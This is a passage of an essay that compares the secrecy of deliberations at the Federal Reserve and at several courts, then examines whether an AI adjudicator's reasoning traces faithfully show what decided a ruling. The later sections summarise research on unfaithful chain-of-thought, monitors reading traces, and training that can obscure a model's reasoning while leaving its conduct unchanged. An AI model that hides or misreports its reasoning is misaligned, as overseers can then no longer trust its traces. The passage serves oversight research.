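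Staff had taped the meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed the recordings were lost when staff reused the tapes, but staff kept a typed copy of each discussion in an archive. Most members learned this in October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The committee soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later formally extended the policy to new ones. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

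The old transcripts record what members said when they thought no outsider would ever read it, including disagreements that the official votes do not show. Meade (2005) read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and found that voting members disagreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time in discussion, but only 7.5% of their official votes were dissents. Members without a vote disagreed 19.3% of the time.

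*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used these records to compare the meetings before and after the discovery. According to Lopes's summary, members voiced less disagreement once they knew that transcripts would come out, while official dissent did not change. Members also became less likely to say one thing in the discussion and vote for another. This resembles the stubbornness that the Brazilian justices described, but it might simply result from members voicing less disagreement. A member who objects in discussion and then votes with the chairman counts as having switched, so if that member keeps quiet instead, the number of switches falls without anyone becoming more stubborn.

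Hansen and colleagues measured how the discussions changed. They compared what the 19 people on the committee at the time of the discovery said in the four years before it and the four years after.

| Change in the average member's contribution | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% |
| Separate statements | −10% (not significant) | −16% |
| Questions | −3% (not significant) | −29% |
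| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% |

In the policy discussion, members spoke less often but at greater length, and they asked fewer questions. Greenspan was right that the debate would become more scripted, but the speeches were not simply bland, since they also contained many more numbers. The Federal Reserve started to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993. If the editors removed brief interjections, their edits account for some of the drop in the number of statements.

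The economy and the way economists everywhere talked about interest rates also changed during those eight years. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members who had spent few years in the Federal Reserve system with those who had spent many. Newer members have more of their reputation still to build, so publication should affect them more. The comparison removes the influence of anything that changed equally for everyone, but it also misses any effect of publication that was equal for both groups.

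To find out what members talked about, the researchers used a program that groups words into topics by how they occur together. They also trained a statistical model on the disagreements Meade had identified to estimate, from a member's choice of topics, how likely that member was to be disagreeing with Greenspan.

In the discussion of the economy, the newer members began to cite more numbers and cover a wider range of topics than their experienced colleagues. The researchers interpret this as the discipline effect, because members can prepare for that part of the meeting. In the policy discussion, where they had to react to Chairman Greenspan, the newer members spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and used less of the language associated with disagreement. This looks like the conformity effect.

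The researchers tried to work out which effect mattered more by measuring members' influence, using a method modelled on Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages. A member has influence if colleagues take up the topics they raise. After 1993 the newer members gained influence, especially over what Greenspan talked about. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect, and that the newer members were contributing more information to the discussions than before.

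That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, though each step is indirect. A member can quote figures to look well prepared without understanding them. Colleagues may also take up a topic because it will read well in five years. The influence measure shows that the newer members influenced what the committee discussed, but not that the committee learned something true from them.

The members may also have moved their real debate into private meetings before the official one. Swank, Swank and Visser, whose model predicts such meetings, argue that this happened at the Federal Reserve after 1993. Hansen and colleagues doubt that it explains their results. The committee follows rules close to those of a federal open-meetings law, which forbids the whole group to meet beforehand. The chairman did visit individual governors in the week before a meeting to tell them which way he was leaning. But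 the regional presidents worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk privately, and the results were stronger among them than in the committee as a whole.

Justice Samuel Alito of the US Supreme Court had the same suspicion about Brazil, and did not believe that the televised conference could be the real one. Rosevear and colleagues mention three retired Brazilian justices who remembered meeting before hearings, sometimes at home, to discuss critical cases or political events, while others denied that such meetings happened. Most of da Silva's interviewees who talked about the present court described too little private discussion rather than a secret conference.

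### Why the two cases differ

| | Brazil's Supreme Court | The Federal Reserve's committee |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Live television of sessions already open to visitors | Publication of transcripts after five years |
| Speeches | Longer | Longer, with more numbers |
| Exchanges between members | More pages of discussion | Fewer statements and questions on policy |
| Disagreement | More dissent in some kinds of case | Less disagreement in discussion, no change in votes |

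The delay is probably part of the explanation. A Brazilian justice who makes a striking speech on live television may be on the news that evening. A central banker's speech stays unread by outsiders for five years, and by then it may interest only specialists. A delayed transcript therefore offers little immediate reward for performing and mostly creates a lasting record of who understood the economy.

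The two audiences also differ in what they can judge. Most people watching a constitutional case can't tell whether a justice has read a precedent correctly, but they can tell who sounds learned and who won an argument. Lopes thinks the justices behave like politicians, and cites research on the US Congress, where sessions grew longer and senators filibustered more often after television arrived. Economists and investors who read the Federal Reserve's transcripts can check whether a member understood the data, so members who want to impress them have a reason to prepare.

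The two institutions already had different habits. Brazilian justices write their own opinions, and dissent carries little stigma among them. The committee under Greenspan expected its members to reach a consensus around his proposal. An audience may have led both groups to do more of what their institution already valued, which was individual display on the court and agreement with the chairman on the committee. Two cases are not enough to separate this explanation from those about delay and audience, because the court and the committee differ in all three respects.

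Members of the same committee can also have different audiences in mind. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) studied the Federal Reserve's committee from 1970 to 2008 and found that after 1993, governors disagreed with the chairman about ten percentage points less often, while the regional presidents changed much less. Instead, presidents whose regions had high unemployment became more inclined to favour lower interest rates, although the committee sets one rate for the whole country. Publication seems to have made the presidents more aware that people in their regions would read what they had said.

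Settling the argument over deliberative secrecy would require opening a secret court to the public, and neither case did that, because the Brazilian court was never closed and the Federal Reserve is not a court. But the Federal Reserve's experience is relevant to proposals for releasing an AI adjudicator's traces after a delay. The members changed how they spoke years before anyone could read the new transcripts, so a delay may do little to stop developers from polishing traces. The choice of audience may matter as much as the delay, because specialist auditors can reward a trace for using the filings accurately, whereas the public may reward it for sounding confident.

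### Whether the decisions became more correct

The Brazilian studies count pages and votes, and neither measure shows whether the court read the constitution correctly. A longer opinion might contain a better argument, or might only repeat one the rapporteur had already made. The justices' views of television's effect on quality are mostly unfavourable. The retired justice who had seen colleagues change their minds in the private council sessions thought the decisions were always better after those meetings. But he was comparing them from memory, and the court had chosen which cases to discuss privately.

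Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate whether Federal Reserve members gave better advice after their deliberations became public. They studied 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings. In their model, the economy is in one of two hidden states, a "recession", when the right policy is to keep interest rates low, or a "boom", when the right policy is to raise them. Each member has some private information about the state, a leaning towards high or low rates, and a wish to look competent and unbiased. The model estimates all of these from the members' recommendations and the economic conditions at the time.

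According to their estimates, publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy in recessions and less likely to in booms. Since recessions in this sense were more common, the overall effect was positive. The improvement came mainly from members hiding their leanings. Someone known for always wanting low rates looks more competent after recommending higher ones when the evidence calls for it. Some members, particularly the regional presidents, also went against what outsiders expected to seem well informed. This made their advice worse, but the effect was smaller.

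This is the most direct evidence so far that openness can improve a committee's decisions, and it counts against the idea that conformity is always harmful. If a judge is biased, pressure to look impartial may bring the ruling closer to the law. But the result depends heavily on the model. The researchers did not check the recommendations against what later happened to prices and jobs, so a recommendation is "correct" only if it matches the state the model infers. They also assume that the right answer is the same for everyone and that real experts always see it. This is more plausible for interest rates than for a disputed constitutional clause. Finally, they leave out any extra preparation that publication prompts, so they may underestimate its benefits.

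## What archives and leaks have shown

Brazil's justices and the Federal Reserve's committee knew that outsiders would follow their discussions. Judges whose papers reach an archive years later, or leak to a newspaper, mostly wrote for colleagues and expected their papers to stay private for a long time. Researchers can therefore compare what those judges told each other with the reasons they published.

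### How long the records stay closed

| Records | Who sets the wait | Wait before outsiders can read them |
|---|---|---|
| France's Constitutional Council: minutes | Parliament | 25 years |
| Germany's Federal Constitutional Court: case files | Parliament | 30 years after the case ends |
| Germany's Federal Constitutional Court: drafts and voting papers | Parliament | 60 years, or 50 for some research on Nazism |
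| US Supreme Court: justices' papers | Each justice, or the heirs | Anything from no wait after the justice's death to 50 years or more |

An earlier internal rule of France's Conseil constitutionnel closed its minutes for sixty years. The law that now applies, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi organique relatif aux archives du Conseil constitutionnel* (2008), shortened the wait to the general period for public archives. The change made it possible to publish the minutes for 1983 to 1986 in a new edition of Mathieu's *Les grandes délibérations du Conseil constitutionnel 1958-1986*.

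At a December 1993 session on a challenge to the election of the former culture minister Jack Lang, the Council's president told the members that everything they said had to stay secret. The Conseil constitutionnel (2023) has since put the minutes online. Prat argued that a promise not to look is hard to keep, and in this case a later parliament shortened the wait before minutes could be released, including those of sessions that had already taken place.

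Under section 35b of the German court's governing statute, available in English as the ACE Project's *Law on the Federal Constitutional Court*, drafts and voting papers from any case that ended after 1966 are still closed in 2026. An amendment in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the *Zehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes* (2024), shortened the sixty-year wait to fifty years for research into possible Nazi influence on the court and its members, if the research requires the papers. Before Germany adopted the thirty- and sixty-year periods, the court strongly resisted requests for files from scholars and journalists, according to a paper from the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament.

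Researchers may never see some German records. They must wait sixty years to read the court's drafts and voting papers, but the court decides many cases in small chambers, and if it does not intend to publish a chamber's decision, it may destroy the papers from that case after thirty years with the Federal Archives' consent.

No American law covers the justices' papers, so justices may keep, destroy, donate or seal them as they like, according to SCOTUSblog. Federal law does require presidents to preserve their records. Justice Thurgood Marshall gave his papers to the Library of Congress, which opened them soon after he died in 1993, when some were only two years old. *How the Supreme Court locks away its own history* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says that Chief Justice William Rehnquist accused the library of "bad judgment" and Marshall's family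 wanted the papers resealed, but the library kept them open. The justices then discussed a common timetable but failed to agree on one.

The justices tried again to agree on how to handle their papers after Justice Antonin Scalia died in 2016 without leaving instructions for his. People who know about those talks remember a consensus but disagree about its terms. Scalia's family gave his papers to Harvard on condition that the files on each case stay closed until the other justices who took part have died, and Ginsburg set a similar condition for hers. Vladeck (2026), in *248. The Justices’ Papers*, estimates that Scalia's case files will stay closed for at least another thirty years. He wants Congress to set one rule for every justice.

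### What the published reasons left out

A French case from 1995 shows how much a published decision can omit. The Constitutional Council had to check the campaign accounts of Édouard Balladur, a losing presidential candidate. Its rapporteurs, officials from two other state institutions, examined the accounts and advised the Council to reject them. The Council approved them that October, and its published decision mentioned nothing that might be a crime. Police later found the rapporteurs' advice in the Council's archives, and Mediapart's *Inside story* published extracts from the rapporteurs' report.

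Roland Dumas, the Council's president in 1995, said publicly twenty years later that the accounts of both Balladur and Jacques Chirac, who won the election, had been irregular. He said he had feared the consequences of annulling Chirac's victory, a motive no reader could have found in the decision. Dumas was describing his own conduct from memory and presented himself as having saved the republic, so his account needs some caution. The rapporteurs' advice in the archive is firmer evidence. The Council was free to overrule that advice and may have had good legal reasons, but the public could not judge those reasons without knowing the advice existed.

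In *Question écrite n° 98354*, Cazeneuve raised the case with the justice minister as an opposition member of parliament. He quoted Jean-Louis Debré, the Council's president in 2010, as saying that the government could ask for the archives to be made public and that the Council itself would then rule on the request. In *Amendement n° 7* (2010), Cazeneuve had also proposed exempting the rapporteurs' reports on presidential campaign accounts from deliberative secrecy.

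The best-known American example is *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), in which the Supreme Court largely kept *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that gave women a constitutional right to abortion. A few centrist justices made the difference, and readers in 1992 knew who they were because they signed a joint opinion. Justice Harry Blackmun's papers, opened in 2004, revealed that these justices had secretly worked together to save *Roe* and that the Court had come close to overturning it.

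The two omissions differ in kind. A judge who switches sides may sincerely believe the reasons he then gives, so *Casey* shows that published reasons can leave out a judge's doubts, but not that the reasons were false. If Dumas's account is right, the reasons published for the Balladur decision were unfaithful, because something else produced it. The hidden split in *Van Gend & Loos* is closer to *Casey*.

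Archived drafts could reveal more than votes do. Miller and Sastri describe many Supreme Court opinions as watered-down versions of earlier drafts. A researcher with the whole series of drafts could see which arguments a justice dropped to keep a colleague's vote, and whether the justice had thought the surviving argument was the strongest.

### Leaks from the US Supreme Court

Journalists have sometimes learned about deliberations decades before an archive would have opened. Epps (2020), in *The Supreme Court is leaking. That’s a good thing*, lists several examples. Chief Justice John Roberts changed his mind while the justices were drafting opinions on President Obama's health-care law, and voted to uphold it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the justices considered protecting gay employees but not transgender ones before protecting both. In a copyright case, Roberts's dissent won over enough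 colleagues to become the majority opinion. All three leaks revealed changes of mind, which secrecy makes possible according to the argument from candour.

In the most famous leak, Politico published Justice Samuel Alito's draft opinion overturning *Roe* in May 2022. The Court ruled in June, giving very similar reasons. The public therefore learned the likely result early but found little sign of a hidden rationale. The leak may also have made the result harder to change, because a justice who then switched sides would have seemed to be giving in to protesters.

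Roberts confirmed that the draft was genuine, called the leak a breach of trust and ordered an investigation, which did not identify the source. Justice Clarence Thomas compared the leak to an infidelity and said that members of the Court now looked over their shoulders. In April 2026 he still spoke of respect among the justices in the past tense, saying "I joined a court that dealt with differences as friends," according to Bloomberg Government's *The Justices Seem Unhappy—and the Emergency Docket Is a Factor*. His remarks suggest that leaks can damage the relationships that private deliberation depends on, though bitter disagreements over the cases could also have damaged them.

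In September 2024 the New York Times described how Roberts had pressed his colleagues in the case about Donald Trump's immunity from prosecution. *How the Supreme Court Secretly Made Itself Even More Secretive*, a Times article reprinted by Reader Supported News, reports that the Court had its clerks and support staff sign nondisclosure agreements that year. The Court would not comment on the agreements. In Truthout's *Supreme Court Is Going to New Lengths to Hide Its Inner Workings*, the legal ethics professor Ellen Yaroshefsky criticised the Court for choosing secrecy over openness about its members' ethics. In *Bonus 207*, Vladeck finds nothing inherently sinister in writing down a rule that everybody already followed.

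That older rule also had drawbacks. Epps points out that clerks understood their duty of confidentiality to cover more than legal arguments. The first clerk to speak out about Alex Kozinski, an appeals judge who resigned after more than a dozen women accused him of sexual harassment, had struggled to reconcile doing so with that duty.

In April 2026 the Times published internal Supreme Court memos from 2016, when the Court suspended the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's programme to cut carbon emissions. The order had given no reasons, so the memos were the first account outsiders had of why the justices acted, and there was no public explanation to compare them with. According to Bloomberg Government's *Leaked Emergency Docket Memos Show Early Supreme Court Split* (2026), the memos revealed a division over emergency rulings that has since widened.

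Lawyers who read the memos disagreed about their importance. The Times presented the order as the birth of the "shadow docket", the Court's practice of deciding urgent matters without full argument. In *The NYT and the 'Shadow Papers'*, Goldsmith (2026) replies that the Court had often settled important questions by unexplained interim orders, including two in 2014 on abortion and same-sex marriage. He thinks this order was new in halting a presidential programme. In *The Non-Scandalous Clean Power Plan Memos*, Baude (2026) found nothing particularly scandalous in the memos. Reviewers with access to a court's internal papers may therefore still disagree about what, if anything, went wrong.

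The Court may since have begun to explain itself more. By early September 2026, it had issued full opinions with four successive grants of emergency relief, and Vladeck suggests that the justices were responding to public criticism. If so, criticism has improved the Court's published reasons, while its deliberations have stayed secret. Meanwhile, Price, Spunt and colleagues (2026) report in *DOJ launches criminal probe into Supreme Court leak*, citing people familiar with the investigation, that the Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation into the 2022 leak.

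### How far to trust the records

The people with the most to lose from an archive often decide what goes into it. Justice Black, for example, had his conference notes burned. The Inquirer's sources also worry that emails and texts will be lost, because they know of no consistent procedure for saving them. Future historians may therefore have a complete set of formal memos but lack the messages that changed a vote.

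Judges who expect historians to read their papers may also write for those historians, much as the Federal Reserve's members spoke differently once they expected publication. They can edit the record too. Blackmun kept a chronicle of his 24 years on the Court and wanted the public to learn from it. A former clerk remembers him saying, "Who cares if we're embarrassed." He was an unusually generous source, but his papers still give only one justice's view of his colleagues. Even in a completely private memo, a judge is trying to persuade its readers and may leave out the consideration that mattered most.

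Leaks avoid some of these problems. The people who wrote the 2016 memos presumably did not expect a newspaper to publish them ten years later, so they had little reason to write for the public. But whoever leaks a document chooses which one and when, often to help one side of an argument, and the other side cannot publish its own papers in reply without also breaking confidentiality. Leaks also show only how judges deliberate when they expect secrecy, not how they would deliberate if publication were the rule.

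These examples also don't show how often published reasons are incomplete, because journalists and historians look for dramatic cases, not files in which the judges agreed for exactly the reasons they gave. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to draw cases at random from a complete archive and compare each judgment with its drafts and votes. The French minutes might allow this for older cases.

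### What a delay protects and what it costs

A waiting period protects working relationships among judges as well as candour. When Blackmun's papers opened, five years after his death, eight of the nine sitting justices had served with him, and the tensions he recorded shocked people at the Court. Epps accepts that live coverage of deliberations could make justices more partisan or rigid, but he would open their papers within a few years of retirement. His proposal would protect judges for most of their careers, but not colleagues who stay on the bench after them.

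The delay in opening court files disadvantages the parties, many of whom will die before the sixty years are up. Germany's Constitutional Court keeps drafts, proposed changes and the reporting judge's notes in a separate envelope that even the parties may not open, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Akteneinsicht beim Bundesverfassungsgericht* (2012). At the US Supreme Court, new law clerks, about three dozen a year, may read some of the old case files in the basement. This teaches the clerks, but not the parties to those cases, how the justices bargain.

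Disclosure can also come after legal time limits have expired. When Balladur later came under criminal investigation over his campaign's funding, one question was whether too much time had passed. According to reasoning set out in a Cour de cassation ruling (2017), the Council's approval of his accounts did not affect the time limit for the concealed offences under investigation. The approval decision was the Council's only public document on the matter and mentioned nothing suspicious, and former members did not speak out until 2011 and 2015. The case could therefore continue, and a special court acquitted him in 2021. Most litigants cannot rely on a rule about concealed crimes, and their deadline to appeal will pass long before any archive opens.

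Even where the law would allow a case to be reopened, disclosure may come too late to correct much. Chirac had left office long before the 1995 minutes were due to open. The Clean Power Plan never took effect, and memos published ten years later could not revive it. By the time historians discovered the split in *Van Gend & Loos*, governments and courts had relied on the judgment for decades, and overturning it would have harmed people outside the original dispute. Delayed release of an AI adjudicator's records would have the same limitation, unless an auditor or appeal court could examine them while the ruling could still be changed.

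## Whether an AI's reasoning trace shows what decided the case

An auditor can test an AI adjudicator's reasoning trace by changing a detail that should make no difference and running the case again. If the ruling changes, the auditor checks whether the trace mentions that detail. Computer scientists have tested language models this way since at least 2023, mostly on exam questions. Historians who obtain a judge's private papers can compare them with the published opinion, but they cannot have the judge decide the case again to see which consideration mattered.

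### How to test a trace

In the usual experiment, the researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer. The researcher then asks the same question with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change. A faithful trace would acknowledge the hint, so the researcher calculates

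faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose traces acknowledge the hint) / (all changed answers).

Deciding what counts as acknowledging a hint is harder than it sounds. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) labels each trace "not mentioned", "mentioned" or "influential". A trace is influential only if at least one step uses the hint as a reason, for example to break a tie. If the hint is a professor's view that the answer is C, and the model notes that view in its trace but justifies C entirely on the merits, the trace is labelled "mentioned". Such a trace is still misleading if the model would have answered B without the hint.

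In the invented case about the intercepted glance, the woman won when her filing came first and lost when the auditor swapped the filings. Two runs are not enough to blame the order, because the model's output is partly random. Suppose the auditor runs the case 100 times each way, and the woman wins 90 times when her filing comes first and 40 times when it comes second. Leaving sampling error aside, at least 50 of the 90 wins depended on the order. If only five of the 90 traces mention the order, at least 45 omit something the ruling depended on. The auditor cannot tell which ones, so the test can show how far to trust the system's traces in general, but not whether a particular trace is faithful.

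### What traces acknowledged on exam questions

In the best-known early study, from 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Developers have since replaced both models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the same method to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. The five kinds of hint that added text to the question changed 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each trace had relied on the hint. As a second measure, software searched the traces for telltale phrases and passed the unclear ones to a panel of three other models.

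| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
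| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two measures differ most for the professor. Nearly every trace mentioned him, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half as relying on him. A reviewer who searched the traces for suspicious words would therefore find them much more revealing than would one who followed the argument.

Faithfulness, as scored by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. A court could therefore choose a model partly for its faithfulness, though it would have to test the models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its 2025 result. This does not show that traces have become more faithful, because Young worded his hints more explicitly, used a different standard of acknowledgement and may have had a newer version of the model. Young also ran each version of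 a question only once, so some answers may have changed by chance, and in those cases there was no influence for the trace to report.

The low score for earlier answers matters for a court that wants to treat like cases alike. An AI adjudicator that knows how it ruled last year may repeat the result. That might be a legitimate use of precedent, but the parties should be able to see that this happened and argue that their case is different.

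Young's sixth hint is the closest to the problem in the glance case. He moved the wrong answer to the top of the list without adding any text. This changed only 186 answers in almost 6,000 runs, so order rarely mattered on these questions. He left those answers out of the faithfulness rates because there was no added wording for the judge to look for. So the experiment gives no estimate of how often a trace would show that the order of filings had decided a case.

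A hint that leads to the right answer may also be harder to find in the trace. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The woman's filing was a helpful hint in this sense because it pushed the system towards the ruling the constitution requires.

The strongest argument for disclosing traces is that they often mention influences that the final answers omit. Young searched traces and answers for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Answers are shorter than traces, so they have less room to mention anything, but a reader with only the answers would still have missed most of the influences recorded in the traces.

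*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers insert a reason into a model's reasoning trace and check whether the model discloses it. In one test, they insert an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. As the title indicates, such text affects the output without the model reporting it. An AI adjudicator's published reasons could likewise omit a step that is plain in its trace.

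### Letting another model read the traces

An auditor might have a second model, called a monitor, read the traces. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of how well this works. Some use planted hints. In others, the monitor has to identify which of a few possible solutions the model used for a mathematics problem.

The score is the product of two rates: the share of real cases that the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every trace scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

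In almost every test, monitors that read the traces did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers. Traces were more revealing when the model reasoned for longer. A smaller model set to high effort could nearly match a larger one set to low effort and was easier to monitor, though it used more computation. A court with a moderate caseload might readily accept that. But monitors scored very low on a test of detecting when the model was telling users what they wanted to hear, and a court would need to watch for the same tendency to please whichever party argues more insistently.

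OpenAI also asked the model afterwards whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped, mainly because the model generated a new trace while answering, and the answers alone helped less. An appeal court that questions an AI adjudicator about its ruling should therefore ask for the trace behind each reply. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

### Tests on legal questions

Researchers who test models on legal cases mostly check whether the ruling changes and seldom examine the trace. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) proposes testing a legal AI with changes that should alter the verdict and changes that should not. In the glance case, the ruling should stay the same if the auditor swaps the filings or changes the woman's job. It should change if she showed the image to the general public, because the definition covers only communications to particular persons. A system that always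 ruled against the police would pass the first two tests and fail the third.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A woman was severely injured in a car accident, and the judges had to choose between the law of Kansas, which capped part of her damages at $250,000, and the law of Nebraska, which did not. The experimenters varied which side was more sympathetic, for example by making a party a paramedic or a drug dealer, but this affected neither GPT-5's decisions nor the judges'. GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it in 52% of cases, though one of the two legal tests arguably left the judges some discretion.

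This is impressive evidence of GPT-5's fidelity to the law, but it can't show whether its traces are faithful, because the irrelevant facts never changed its answer and so there was no hidden influence to find in a trace. The judges' results are more useful here. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%, and Posner and Saran suspect that they thought it unjust to limit a badly injured woman's compensation. Posner and Saran found this pattern by comparing rulings across many cases. Auditors could look for similar patterns in an AI adjudicator's rulings without reading its traces, and Posner and Saran found one in GPT-4o, an older model.

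Frequent citation of the law is weaker evidence that the law decided the case. In the earlier experiment with a mock appeal, *Judge AI* found that GPT mentioned the statute in 76% of its short explanations, compared with 34% for judges and 46% for law students. GPT's figure measures how the model writes its reasons, which developers can train directly.

A trace can also accurately report reasoning that relied on a false source. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) altered the legal documents they gave to models, for instance by changing the date on which a rule took effect. The models tended to rely on false sources that looked authoritative, and larger models were more prone to this. If a party included such a document in its filing, the AI adjudicator's trace might cite it as the reason for the ruling. A reviewer would have to check the document itself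 to find the error.

### Reasoning and justification compared as arguments

Many disputes have no agreed answer, so researchers can't plant a hint towards a wrong one. They can still ask whether the reasoning stands up to questioning and whether the published reasons make the same argument. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert did this in September 2026 in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, using nine models and 200 moral dilemmas chosen because neither option was clearly right. They collected the reasoning each model produced before its verdict and the justification it gave with the verdict, and examined the two separately.

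Claude Sonnet 4.6 first identified the main type of argument in each text, using a list by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and two co-authors. The types include arguments from consequences, from analogy and from an established rule. Each type comes with standard critical questions. For an argument from consequences, one such question is how likely the consequences are. Claude adapted these questions to the dilemma, and the model under test answered them.

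Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then scored the answers, both one by one and as a whole. They judged whether the claims were acceptable and relevant, and whether they gave sufficient grounds for the conclusion. Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges make 7,200 possible sets of scores. The researchers obtained 6,778, mainly because GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted and could not be scored. The judges agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed on any criterion, and people settled the rest.

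The models' defenses of their reasoning scored higher than their defenses of their justifications on every criterion except the relevance of individual answers, where nearly all scores were close to the maximum. All eight models with readable reasoning showed this advantage, but it was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.035 for acceptability and 0.027 for grounds.

The type of argument changed more. Depending on the model, the justification used a different type from the reasoning in about 20% to 42% of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, while arguments that weigh an action against values were less common in the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text written for a reader. When the reasoning relied on an established rule, the justification did so only half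 the time.

That last figure would be alarming in a court, whose published reasons are supposed to rest on the governing text. An AI adjudicator's instructions would probably produce the opposite mismatch. Its reasons would cite Article 12 because judgments are expected to cite the law, even if the reasoning in its trace was mostly about the effect on police investigations. A reviewer would need both the trace and the reasons to notice either mismatch.

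Several features of the study could exaggerate the differences. A model defending its reasoning had both the reasoning and the justification, but a model defending its justification had only the justification. The study included no test without this advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone classified the arguments, so inconsistent labelling may account for some of the mismatches. For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" was a summary from the developer. The traces were usually longer than the justifications, but length does not seem to explain the result, since Claude's summaries were shorter than its justifications and still scored better.

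About 18% of the scored defences failed on some criterion, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for two-thirds of these failures. Claude was also one of the judges, but GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences about as often for not dealing adequately with the questions. Llama scored lower partly because it often ignored the required format. Most of the weak defences qualified a claim under questioning without abandoning it. This counts as a fault in the scoring, although a judge ought to narrow a claim after hearing a good objection.

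The study also cannot show which argument produced a verdict, because a model could defend a trace very well even if the order of the options had decided the answer. The study is good evidence that published reasons are an unreliable guide to the trace, but the planted hints are better evidence of whether the trace reliably shows what decided the case.

### How training changes the trace

Developers can reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its traces. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* cites a 2025 OpenAI experiment as evidence that penalising the content of traces can hide a model's reasoning without changing its conduct. This supports the earlier worry that a developer who trained a model not to produce embarrassing traces might leave its rulings unchanged.

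This kind of training can also happen by accident. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the system that assigns rewards in training. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Henselmans and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 as both subject and judge. Redwood considers the traces significantly less trustworthy as a result, though exposure does not prove that they changed. It also credits Anthropic for reporting the problem, which outsiders could hardly have found.

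A developer that never rewards traces may still change them by rewarding the final text. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. Suppose a developer rewards an AI adjudicator for published reasons that sound impartial. The model may learn to write everything in that tone, including its traces. The model also generates its reasons from the trace, so traces that sound impartial are more likely to lead to rewarded reasons, and training reinforces those traces.

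The evidence for this spillover is recent and fairly narrow. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) first reported it, from a single task. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that the task was easy enough to need little or no reasoning, and that the model could have learned a trick specific to it. The later paper found the effect in additional settings. Its own summary, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports that two countermeasures made traces more informative in two of three settings, with no loss of task performance.

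Other training seems to do little harm to how well traces can be monitored. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI followed two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that traces became easier to monitor at first and did not get noticeably worse later. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models and rewarded them only for correct answers in the right format. Averaged across the two models, monitoring scores rose by 0.06 to 0.17 over the first 300 steps, depending on the training material, then changed by between −0.04 and +0.09 over the next 500. Practice at following instructions helped most, and getting better at the tasks did not reliably make traces more informative.

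These results are compatible if the difference comes from what training rewards. Rewarding correct answers puts little pressure on a model to make its reasoning presentable, whereas rewarding how its text looks may teach it to make all its text look good. If so, a developer preparing a model for an AI court would do less damage to the reasoning trace by training on cases that the governing text clearly settles than by training on readers' preferences among published reasons.

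### Telling a model that people will read its trace

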